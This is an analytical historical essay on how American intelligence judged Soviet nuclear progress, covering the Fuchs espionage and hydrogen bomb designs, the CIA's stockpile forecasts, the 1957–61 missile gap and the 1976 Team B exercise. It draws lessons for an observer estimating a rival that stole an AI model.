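Oppenheimer doubted from the beginning that Fuchs had helped the Soviets develop a hydrogen bomb. According to his colleague Abraham Pais, Oppenheimer hoped Fuchs had told them everything he knew about it, because that would set them back several years.

Bethe made the technical case in May 1952, in a secret history for the AEC. Hirsch and Mathews obtained part of it almost forty years later. The design that physicists reviewed in 1946 was a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb at one end would heat some of the deuterium until its nuclei fused, and the heat from that fusion would spread the reaction through the rest. The physicists had to work out how to start the reaction and how to keep it going.

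Deuterium needs a temperature of many hundreds of millions of degrees to ignite, which is more than an atomic bomb can supply. Teller's group planned to add some tritium, which fuses with deuterium at a lower temperature. In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that this would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed. Making that much would have meant giving up a lot of plutonium, because a reactor that makes one kilogram of tritium could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs.

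Fermi and Ulam then studied what would happen if the deuterium did ignite. They found that it would probably lose heat faster than the reaction produced it, so the burning would die out. The design might have worked if deuterium nuclei had fused two or three times as readily as the physicists assumed, but measurements the next year showed that they fused even less readily.

Early in 1951, a year after Fuchs's arrest, Ulam and Teller devised a hydrogen bomb design that worked. It compressed the fuel to a very high density before igniting it. In the version the laboratory adopted, radiation from an atomic bomb compressed the fuel. Bethe called the new design almost the exact opposite of the 1946 design and thought a series of accidents had led to it. He wrote that if the Soviets had relied on Fuchs, they must have failed in the same way as the Americans and wasted a great deal of effort. He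 also thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had found the new design themselves.

Teller replied to Bethe later in 1952. He admitted that the detailed 1946 design was probably impractical, but pointed out that physicists had discussed using radiation to compress fuel at the 1946 conference, which Fuchs had attended and Bethe had not. Teller considered the 1951 invention a fairly slight change to ideas that many people already had in 1946. He also remarked that someone who had not made an invention was badly placed to judge how accidental it was. Work at Los Alamos had been almost at a standstill from 1946 to 1950, he wrote, so Americans could not rule out that the Soviets had moved ahead.

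Bethe and Teller both had personal reasons for their views. Bethe wanted to show that the laboratory had not been slow, and Teller wanted a faster program and a second laboratory. Documents that Russia released in the 1990s support part of each man's argument. In 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had proposed igniting the Super by using radiation to compress a small amount of fuel, and Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description in March 1948. Teller was therefore right that Fuchs knew about the idea. But Soviet physicists did not see how to build a bomb around it until 1954. One of their groups spent years on a tube of deuterium much like the American Super and abandoned it only that year, largely as Bethe had predicted.

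An outsider who learned in 1950 that the Soviets had the American plans could not have known the plans were bad, because the Americans did not know either. A developer whose research is stolen may overestimate the value of what it lost if it has not yet tested the ideas.

### Counting Soviet bombs

American analysts also had to forecast how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would build. The CIA published its first full study of the question, *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* (ORE 91-49), in April 1950. It tentatively forecast 100 bombs sometime in 1953 and, with even less certainty, 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. In June 1953 the CIA (1953) issued a National Intelligence Estimate, NIE-65, which gave a range of 335 to 1,000 bombs by mid-1957.

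The table compares these forecasts with year-end counts by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which historians often use.

| American estimate | Soviet bombs forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | At most 20 to 50 in 1955 | 200 in 1955 |
| Loper, February 1950 | Up to the American level of about 200, already | 1 in 1949, 5 in 1950 |
| ORE 91-49, April 1950 | 100 during 1953 | 50 in 1952, 120 in 1953 |
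| ORE 91-49, April 1950 | 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955 | 150 in 1954, 200 in 1955 |
| NIE-65, June 1953 | 335 to 1,000 by mid-1957 | 426 in 1956, 660 in 1957 |

By these figures, the CIA's estimates were far too low in 1948 and about right in 1950 and 1953, while Loper's upper limit was many times too high. But the later count is also an estimate, and its figures for the early years may rest partly on what American intelligence believed at the time. It gives 25 bombs for 1951, when Burr's documents suggest the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable ones. The close match between the CIA's 1953 estimate and the later count is therefore weaker evidence of good analysis than it seems.

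The early test explains only part of the increase in the forecasts between 1948 and 1950. The two ceilings of 1948, 20 bombs after two years and 50 after five, both imply a rate of about ten a year. At that rate, a program that tested its first bomb in August 1949 would have had about 60 by 1955. ORE 91-49 forecast 200, so the analysts must also have raised their estimate of the production rate by a factor of about three.

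American analysts had started raising their estimates before they knew about either the Soviet test or Fuchs. Steury reports that they raised their estimate of the Soviet capacity to expand a stockpile after finding signs of larger uranium reserves in 1948. In July 1949 they assumed that the Soviets would extract twice as much plutonium from each ton of uranium as the Americans had been. Arneson noted that if the Soviets did not, the forecast might be up to double what it should be. The CIA sent a draft of ORE 91-49 to the other agencies on 10 February 1950, eight days after Fuchs's arrest, but the agencies had been working on the subject since October. His exposure probably had much less effect on these numbers than on Loper's.

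The forecasts still had a weak basis in 1951, after the Soviet Union had tested three bombs. The CIA had some evidence of what those three contained, but nothing specific about the weapons in the stockpile. Its analysts estimated how much plutonium and enriched uranium Soviet plants could make, assumed a mixture of bomb types, and calculated the number of weapons. In September 1953, according to the Eisenhower Foundation, Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, advised President Eisenhower that such uncertainty made an agreement to put nuclear materials under United Nations control impractical for the time being.

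In ORE 91-49, the CIA saw no firm basis for assuming that the Soviet Union, though it now had the bomb, intended to attack. It expected Soviet policy to stay the same at least through 1950, and thought Soviet leaders would prefer revolution and subversion to war even if they became stronger than the United States. But it warned that about 200 bombs, delivered on the right targets, might knock the United States out of a war, and that Soviet leaders who believed this might be tempted to strike.

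The intelligence branches of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented, on different grounds. The CIA saw no prospect of early agreement, so it published the estimate with the dissents attached. Analysts could broadly agree on how many bombs the Soviets would have and still disagree about what the Soviets would do with them.

### Forecasting from the stolen design

In June 1953, NIE-65 reported no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a hydrogen bomb, so it based its estimate partly on what Fuchs had given away. It said that Soviet tests of fusion reactions "based on the disclosures of Fuchs" might take place by the middle of that year, but that a full-scale device on the same basis was very unlikely before mid-1954. It added that Soviet scientists might also have found their own approach, in which case a test was possible by mid-1954, and that new espionage could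 lead to an earlier test.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion on 12 August 1953, two months after the estimate. The date fitted the CIA's estimate for experiments based on Fuchs's information, but the design was Soviet. Andrei Sakharov had proposed it in 1948. It alternated layers of uranium and light fusion fuel around an atomic bomb, so physicists called it the Layer Cake. Its force was equal to about 400,000 tons of TNT, roughly twenty times that of the first Soviet bomb. Most of the energy still came from splitting uranium, and many American scientists did not consider it a true hydrogen bomb, but an aircraft could carry it. Soviet physicists had reached this result about a year earlier than the CIA had thought possible for independent work.

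On 22 November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a bomb in which radiation compressed the fuel, as in the American design of 1951. Hirsch and Mathews suspect that Soviet scientists got the essential clue from fallout. The first American test of the new design, in November 1952, spread debris around the world, and a competent laboratory could have inferred from its mix of atoms that the fuel had been compressed. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, had opposed the test partly because the debris could give the Soviets such a clue. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the Soviets would have needed about three years to understand the clue and build a bomb. Hirsch and Mathews found that British scientists did learn the principle from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had shared with them.

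Soviet participants denied that they had learned the principle from American fallout. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the American test to look for traces, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. He and others said they had found the principle themselves in the spring of 1954. Hirsch and Mathews show that the Soviets could have learned it from the fallout, but not that they did. If they did, they needed no spy for it, because the American test had released the evidence into the open air.

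### How many years espionage saved

The first Soviet atomic bomb clearly relied on espionage. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design laboratory, acknowledged in 1993 that it was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. His scientists had a better design of their own, but in the tense years after the war they chose the one they knew would work. They tested their own design on 24 September 1951. It weighed about half as much as the copy and was nearly twice as powerful. In October an aircraft dropped a third bomb, which used both plutonium and enriched uranium.

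The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1951), the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, ranked Fuchs first among the spies in a study of the damage from atomic espionage. They concluded that he and three others had together advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, writing in the 1990s with access to Soviet sources, estimated that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. By his estimate, their first test would otherwise have come between August 1950 and August 1951, rather than in August 1949. The Soviets tested their own design in September 1951, which roughly fits the later date, although its designers had also learned from building the copy of the American bomb. Espionage saved the Soviets little of the industrial work, such as mining uranium and building reactors, which largely set the pace.

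The CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet test was mid-1953, 46 months after the test took place. If espionage saved the Soviets 12 to 24 months, as Holloway estimates, it accounts for between a quarter and a half of that error. The rest came from underestimating Soviet uranium, industry and science. An official who credited the test entirely to Soviet ability in the autumn of 1949 therefore overestimated that ability by at most two years.

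An official who attributed Soviet progress entirely to theft after February 1950 would have made a more lasting mistake, expecting the Soviets to fall further behind once the spies were caught and failing to foresee the improved bomb of 1951 or the Layer Cake. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a stolen design, four years after the United States. The gap was three years for a full hydrogen bomb, for which the stolen design was of little use.

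## The missile gap, 1957–1961

In December 1957, American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, ready by about 1961. In the middle of that year it had four. Americans called the Soviet lead they feared the *missile gap*. The Soviet Union had not stolen its first ICBM. Its engineers had learned from German specialists and equipment that they took home after the war, but the analysts knew this and thought the program had largely outgrown German help by 1948. They also judged the new missile itself fairly accurately. The case shows that an observer can start from a rival's real success and know where it came from, but still forecast badly.

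### From one test to 500 missiles

On 21 August 1957 the Soviets launched the R-7, which Americans later called the SS-6, from a new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. They fired another on 7 September. Rockets from the same range put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October and a much heavier satellite on 3 November. Since mid-1953 the Soviets had also fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles from an older range near Stalingrad, 22 of them in August 1957 alone, and few had failed in flight.

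The American agencies assessed this evidence in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a Special National Intelligence Estimate. They worked out from the satellite weights Moscow announced that the rockets were powerful enough to carry a warhead to the United States. They also recognized that Sputnik did not prove the Soviets could hit a target thousands of miles away, which requires more accurate guidance than putting a satellite into orbit. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy thought the first two launches had been satellite tests and that flight tests of a weapon had not yet begun.

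The agencies were much bolder in forecasting numbers. They defined a "first" capability as ten missiles with trained crews at finished launch sites, and a "substantial" one as 500, and they called both definitions arbitrary. They expected the first ten between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* records that the previous forecast had been 1960 or 1961. The agencies judged that the Soviets could produce missiles, build launch sites and train crews fast enough to have 100 missiles a year after the first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

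The figure of 500 was an estimate of what the Soviets could do. The agencies turned it into something close to a prediction by adding that the Soviet Union "will seek to acquire a substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible." They reasoned that Soviet planners probably saw great military and political advantages in being first, but they cited no evidence of a Soviet decision to build 500 missiles. In the conclusions, the Army's intelligence chief disputed the missile's range, but no agency disputed the claim about Soviet aims.

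The number mattered because the United States depended on bombers at a few dozen bases, and a few hundred missiles might destroy them before they could take off. A committee of private experts under H. Rowan Gaither had warned President Eisenhower of this in a secret report in November 1957. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan said the committee had predicted a year of maximum danger, which he believed was 1961.

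### The forecasts and the count

The forecasts fell as the Soviets tested more slowly than expected. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, describes a panel of outside missile experts that advised the agency's director. In November 1958 the panel expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15, so the panel concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a deliberate pace, not as a crash effort. Most agencies accepted this but still expected hundreds of missiles.

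From February 1960 the agencies forecast the number of launchers, because missiles in storage are of little use in a first attack.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Main figure | Army and Navy | Air Force | Number deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | Up to 500 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | Low end of the range | 185 | 4 |
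| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | Low end of the range | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | that month | 10–25 | No dissent | About 50 | 4 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | No dissent | About 250 | 91 |

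The numbers deployed are those Parkinson and Potter report from American analysis later in the 1960s. A 1963 National Intelligence Estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, also put the whole SS-6 force at four launchers in one place. That count excludes launchers at the test range, which could have fired a few missiles in an emergency. The agencies allowed for those launchers in their September 1961 figure. The main figures for August 1960 are the CIA's own, and those for mid-1961 come from a CIA memorandum of the following May.

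The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, but the forecast for mid-1963 was only four or five times too high. The Soviet Union built a large missile force, but it started later than the Americans expected and used a different missile. An analyst who concluded from the low 1961 count that the Soviets were not interested in ICBMs would also have been wrong.

### How the analysts reached such high numbers

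In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the NIEs, wrote a note for briefings to Congress, which is reproduced in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Kent said that his analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests because they detected almost every successful launch. Their evidence on production and deployment was so poor that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but they gave them because the threat was so important. According to a June 1961 annex (CIA, 1961), analysts could estimate bomber numbers from good information on factories and air units, but for missiles they relied far more on indirect evidence, such as Soviet military thinking.

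US intelligence agencies often based their estimates on how many missiles the Soviets could produce rather than how many they had produced. In February 1960, the main forecast ranged from the output of one missile factory to the output of two. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) estimated that one large, efficient plant could have made 200 to 300 ICBMs by then. It acknowledged that the real number might be quite different, but the agencies had no better basis for an estimate.

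They also assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely because they kept testing it. But the same rocket launched Soviet spacecraft, and it suited that job better than war. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, roughly twice as much as the American Atlas missile, and needed a railway line to its launch site. Its very cold liquid fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so crews could not keep the missile ready to fire. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for a smaller missile. The historian Tim Naftali, speaking at the JFK Library, said that Khrushchev also wanted to move money from the military to consumer goods after he visited the United States in 1959, and used boasts about missiles to hide the weakness.

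The analysts were partly *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that a rival will reason as their own side would. American planners had calculated that a few hundred ICBMs could devastate the main American cities and bomber bases. They thought Soviet planners had done similar calculations and would want about that many. The United States was also deploying its first ICBMs while it developed better ones, so it was easy to expect the Soviets to do the same.

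But comparison with the American program also gave a clue that the Soviets were not building a large missile force. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the problem, asked American contractors what a large missile program involved. Inlow calculated that 500 operational missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Such an effort should have left obvious signs, but the analysts found none. They might have trusted the comparison more if they could have seen more of the Soviet Union.

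U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reports that Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down the U-2 of Francis Gary Powers, who had been due to photograph two suspected missile bases, and flights over the country ended. That spring an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range and did not rate any other site as even probable.

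The agencies reasoned that a lack of evidence did not prove a lack of missiles. This was true, but the argument grew weaker the larger the force they assumed. If photographs covered a random 30% of the places where a base could be, to use an invented figure, they would miss a single base 70% of the time but would miss all of twelve separate bases only about 1.4% of the time. The main estimate in June 1961 assumed 10 to 15 bases. The real search was less conclusive than this example, because a photograph could be unclear or show a site before construction had begun. Still, the Army and Navy were right to treat the failure to find bases as evidence that the Soviets had few. They also pointed out that the SS-6 was cumbersome and that a prototype of an operational launch site had not appeared at the test range until 1960.

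Agency interests help to explain the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles, but not the whole disagreement. The Air Force gave the highest figures, and because it operated the American bombers and ICBMs, a large Soviet force strengthened its case for more money. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget, so they had a reason to prefer low figures, which turned out to be much nearer the truth. The State Department did not buy missiles, yet in June 1961 its intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, estimated 75 to 125 launchers, more than the CIA did. He wanted the NIE to state the largest force that the Soviets could have, which he put at 200.

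Beliefs about Soviet aims also influenced estimates of the missile force. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought the Soviets wanted military superiority over the United States, so he expected a large force and blamed Soviet secrecy when nobody could find it. In the June 1961 estimate he wrote that if some suspected sites proved to be mistakes, others would undoubtedly take their place. An observer who reasons this way will not learn from a failed search. According to Kaplan, even CIA analysts hesitated to report very low numbers. Almost everyone thought the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, and 40 or 50 missiles would not have been enough to do that. The analysts had used an assumption about intentions to estimate the force, and the large estimate then seemed to confirm the assumption.

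The projected gap also depended on how many missiles the United States was expected to have. Bird and Bird write that people compared projected Soviet forces with the American missiles already in government plans. This made the gap look larger than any that was likely to occur, because the Soviet figure assumed a determined effort, while the American one assumed that Washington would not respond. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded that the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, explain why the agencies had changed the basis of their estimates. Dulles answered that they also had more evidence. The new method was an improvement, though its critics could reasonably ask how the agencies knew what the Soviets intended.

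In November 1968 a CIA official, Howard Stoertz, drafted a talking paper on the episode for the agency's director to use with the incoming Nixon administration. He admitted that the NIEs had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force and had "contributed" to the crisis, but wrote that they had not caused it. He blamed Soviet successes in missiles and space, and public comparisons of Soviet capabilities with American plans. The intelligence agencies had not made those comparisons or published their estimates, he noted, although both defenders and critics of the administration used them. Stoertz was defending his own agency, but the dates partly support him. Sputnik had alarmed the public, and the Gaither committee had delivered its warning, before the agencies forecast 500 missiles in December 1957.

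### What the British made of the same evidence

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepared estimates for British ministers and military chiefs, worked from raw intelligence very similar, and perhaps identical, to what the Americans had, but its estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. Most of the difference must therefore have come from what the analysts assumed about the Soviet Union, and the evidence could reasonably have supported a lower estimate than the American one.

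But for most of the period, British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain, were relatively poor, so the British did not simply have better methods. Analysts in both countries were also slow to change their minds. Perhaps the British assumptions worked for ICBMs, because the Soviet Union was building few of them, but led to mistakes about its shorter-range missiles.

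The Americans did better on the shorter-range missiles, at least by 1961. In June they estimated that the Soviets would very soon have 250 to 300 medium-range missiles ready to launch, and satellite photographs that summer supported the figure. They wrongly thought the missiles were in mobile units, when most or all were at fixed sites. The same estimate was far too high on longer-range missiles. An observer deciding whether to trust an estimate might therefore learn more from the evidence for that particular number than from the agency's general record.

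### How the estimate came down in 1961

Several sources corrected the forecast within about a year. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from Corona, its secret photographic satellite program. That mission provided more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined, although the satellite images were less sharp. In December another satellite photographed Plesetsk, in the north, which proved to be the only operational SS-6 base.

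A new Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam in October 1960 and killed the head of the missile forces, Marshal Nedelin. Moscow said he had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed unusual flights to the test range, followed by three months without missile launches, and later heard of hundreds of casualties. Flight tests in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had a second type of ICBM, the SS-7, which used fuel that crews could store in the missile. If a better weapon was coming, the Soviets had less reason to deploy many SS-6s.

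Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, reported in the spring of 1961 that the gap was a hoax. He said that Khrushchev had almost no ICBMs but would eventually have many. The analysts could not rely on one man's word, but his account fitted the growing evidence for a second missile. In June they cut their main estimate to 50–100 launchers and considered, for the first time in an NIE, that they might have found so few sites because few existed.

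New photographs that summer settled most of the argument. Pictures of the test range had shown the analysts what a Soviet launch site looked like, and they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely. The September NIE (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961) lists five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places that nobody had suspected. Many of the suspected sites turned out to be empty. The analysts cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers and said that the number would not rise much for some months. The Air Force also lowered its estimate, but only to about 50.

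### Did the missile gap cause the American build-up?

Eisenhower had started the main American missile programs before the Soviets tested the R-7. He gave the Atlas and Titan ICBMs high priority in 1955. In 1956, the Navy began work on Polaris, a missile for submarines. American leaders already wanted missiles that could reach the Soviet Union, and the Army, Navy and Air Force were competing to build them.

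Bird and Bird write that the United States began or sped up about a dozen strategic weapon programs in response to the Soviet successes of 1957. In early 1958 the Air Force won approval for Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM that could wait in an underground silo and launch within minutes. Its designers had started work before Sputnik, but the alarm afterward made it easier to get money. The Gaither committee had wanted about 600 ICBMs instead of the planned 80, and a huge program of fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of this because he thought the committee's report exaggerated the danger and that the cost would hurt the economy. He did increase the planned number of ICBMs modestly and put more bombers on alert. The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, and Bird and Bird think it was probably ahead from then on.

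John F. Kennedy had accused Eisenhower of losing the missile race. In January 1961, days after taking office, Kennedy ordered faster work on Polaris. In February his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he saw no missile gap, and the White House quickly disowned the remark. The agencies had still not corrected their forecast in March, when Kennedy asked Congress for 29 Polaris submarines instead of 19 and for money to double the capacity to produce Minutemen. His stated reason for these increases was that the United States needed missiles that could survive an attack and strike back. That reason applied even if the Soviets were not ahead, although it was more urgent if they were.

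After the estimate of Soviet missiles was corrected in September 1961, the Kennedy administration approved still more American missiles, eventually settling on 1,000 Minutemen and 41 Polaris submarines. The lack of large cuts suggests that the missile gap was not the main cause of the build-up. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball attributed these totals largely to bargaining in Washington. Air Force leaders wanted thousands of Minutemen, some White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough, and McNamara chose a number he could defend to Congress. Kennedy had also promised a stronger defense, and contractors and members of Congress had an interest in continuing the programs.

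The administration also had military reasons to continue the build-up. The September estimate still forecast 75 to 125 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, after which the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year. The Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in Berlin, and many American planners wanted enough missiles to attack Soviet forces as well as cities. Belief in the gap therefore probably caused part of the acceleration of 1958–1961, but it does not explain why the build-up went so far. Kennedy remained curious about where the idea had come from. In a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, McNamara blamed patriotic but emotional people in the Pentagon for the myth, and Kennedy joked that he had helped to spread it himself.

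### The disclosure of October 1961 and the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told businessmen that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. He reassured allies and warned Khrushchev not to use force over Berlin. Some historians and former officials think the speech also gave Khrushchev a reason to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

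Hilsman argued in his 1967 memoir, *To Move a Nation*, that Soviet leaders had always known they had few ICBMs, but now they knew that the Americans knew it too. They could no longer gain anything by bluffing, and they had reason to fear that Washington would exploit its advantage. The medium-range missiles they already had offered a quick remedy, because they could reach much of the United States from Cuba. The Soviets planned to install 40 launchers there for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. They had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, so the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of land-based launchers that could reach the United States.

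The timing only weakly supports this argument. Khrushchev proposed the deployment in May 1962, seven months after Gilpatric spoke, and other events could have prompted it. The United States had backed a failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow the Cuban government. It was also placing missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. Khrushchev said in his memoirs that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba, but that the missiles would also have helped equalize the balance of power.

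The columnist Joseph Alsop had already published the main conclusion of the new NIE on 25 September, before Gilpatric's speech. Even if every official had kept quiet, Soviet leaders might have noticed that Washington was behaving more confidently. Silence would also have left American allies to face Soviet threats over Berlin without knowing how weak the Soviet missile force was. The exposure of Soviet weakness may have contributed to Khrushchev's decision, but it is hard to show that he would have decided differently without the speech.

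The argument is still relevant to an observer who discovers that a rival got its AI model by theft. Announcing that the rival cannot build such a model itself could calm people who feared a lasting lead and were calling for a race, but the rival's leaders may then look for a quick way to restore their position, perhaps by stealing again. The observer might therefore do better to tell allies and the rival privately first, although the corrected estimate of Soviet missiles leaked within days.

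### From missiles to a stolen model

The missile gap is most relevant to estimating how many AI systems a rival can use. The successful Soviet test in 1957 showed that Soviet engineers could build an ICBM, but not how many they would deploy. High test scores likewise don't show how many copies of a model a laboratory can run or whether its government will use them for anything dangerous. To estimate those things, an observer needs evidence about chips, electricity and spending. An observer who assumes from one good result that a rival will produce as much as its industry could will repeat the mistake made about Soviet missiles in 1957, whether or not the model was stolen.

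Learning that a rival AI program had relied on hidden theft would correct an observer's view of its engineers, but the observer would still have to judge its plans. The analysts of 1957 did not misjudge Soviet engineers, but they had trouble judging Soviet plans, even though the technology was the Soviets' own.

Software also leaves less time to correct an estimate. The agencies thought a launch complex took 18 to 24 months to prepare, so satellites had a chance to find it before it was ready. A thief with enough chips can start running a stolen model almost at once. Forecasts based on capacity are therefore less likely to be far off for the number of copies a rival will soon run than they were for missiles.

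Satellites could settle the missile gap dispute because the missiles were large and stayed in one place. Photographs of data centers can help an observer estimate the maximum computing power a rival has, but they cannot show who trained the model running there.

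## Team B and the estimate of Soviet intentions, 1976

After overestimating Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, American analysts repeatedly underestimated through the 1960s how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build. In 1976 their critics were allowed to review the secret evidence, and a panel of outsiders known as Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and believed they could win a nuclear war. Theft played no part in the dispute. By then the analysts and their critics could both count Soviet missiles fairly well, and they disagreed mainly about what the missiles were for.

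### The forecasts that were too low

Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, compares the forecasts with the later counts in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

| Year of estimate | Forecast for | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
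| 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The forecasts for the next year or two were mostly accurate. For later years the analysts had to assume what Soviet leaders wanted, and in 1965 they assumed the goal was "a satisfactory deterrent," which a few hundred missiles could provide. In its 1964 dissent, even Air Force intelligence, which usually gave the highest figures, forecast only 600 to 900 launchers for 1970.

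The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made these errors a public issue in 1974. He compared the forecasts defense secretaries had given Congress with what the Soviets later deployed, and found that the forecasts had usually been too low. This contradicted the common belief that Americans habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove the arms race.

Wohlstetter's comparison showed that the analysts had underestimated how much the Soviets would build, but not that the Soviets were preparing to win a war. A Soviet government that only wanted to match the 1,054 American ICBMs would also have built far more than the analysts predicted. The Soviets went on to build about 500 more ICBMs than the United States had, but the United States still had more warheads and many more long-range bombers.

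### How the exercise worked

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House, thought the estimates still understated Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, proposed that President Ford authorize a "competitive analysis." The CIA's director, William Colby, suggested that the board first examine an estimate then under way. The board did so, found weaknesses, and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed. This account comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978).

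Two of the three outside panels studied technical questions, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the other Soviet defenses against low-flying bombers. The third studied Soviet objectives, and it is the panel people usually mean by Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members included Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz.

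Team B's own report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says that the organizers deliberately picked members known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. An internal CIA memorandum, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, also says the selection was "by design." The panel's task was to see whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested.

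The panel of outsiders first met on 18 August 1976 and had at most twelve weeks to read a vast amount of material and write a draft. Its report is dated 1 December, and the agencies' own estimate followed on 21 December, according to *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*. The panel and the agencies' analysts worked separately, then met for three formal debates. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to face well-known and articulate opponents, which the Senate committee thought was a mistake.

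That December, The New York Times reported that the outsiders had completely reversed the official estimate. The Senate committee called this incorrect. The 1975 estimate had already discussed whether Soviet leaders wanted some form of nuclear superiority. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who sided with the panel, wrote that the 1976 estimate mentioned Soviet thinking about winning wars but still judged both sides' forces by whether they could retaliate. The exercise may have strengthened a shift already under way at the agencies.

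### The panel's case

Team B argued that the analysts' sources had shaped their conclusions. Satellites and listening posts supplied "hard" data about weapons, so the agencies studied Soviet missiles in detail but gave little thought to why the Soviet Union wanted them. A forecast needs some assumption about purpose, and the panel said the analysts had supplied one by mirror-imaging. They saw nuclear war as suicide, military spending as waste and arms control as a shared interest, and they assumed Moscow did too.

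The panel wanted analysts to give more weight to Soviet history, military writings and speeches to domestic audiences. It thought these showed that Soviet leaders rejected *mutual assured destruction*, the idea that neither side can gain from a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. In an official estimate summarized in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (2023), the agencies shared part of this view, agreeing that the Soviets had not accepted that idea and wanted to keep increasing their power.

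The panel also noted that Soviet ICBMs could lift much heavier payloads than American ones. The Soviet Union had hardened more than 700 command facilities against nuclear attack, was building shelters for civilians, and was researching ways to destroy missiles, satellites and submarines. The estimates covered these programs separately and described each as tolerable. The panel thought that the programs together showed a drive for superiority, and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

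Team B was right that analysts should add up such evidence, but its combined weight depends on whether the programs have a common cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 30% probability that a rival seeks superiority, and that each of five programs is 1.5 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. If the programs are independent pieces of evidence, the probability rises to 76%. If all five follow from one decision, such as a decision to prepare for any possible war, they count as one piece of evidence and the probability rises only to 39%. The panel treated Soviet planning as highly unified, which made the programs fit together better but also less independent.

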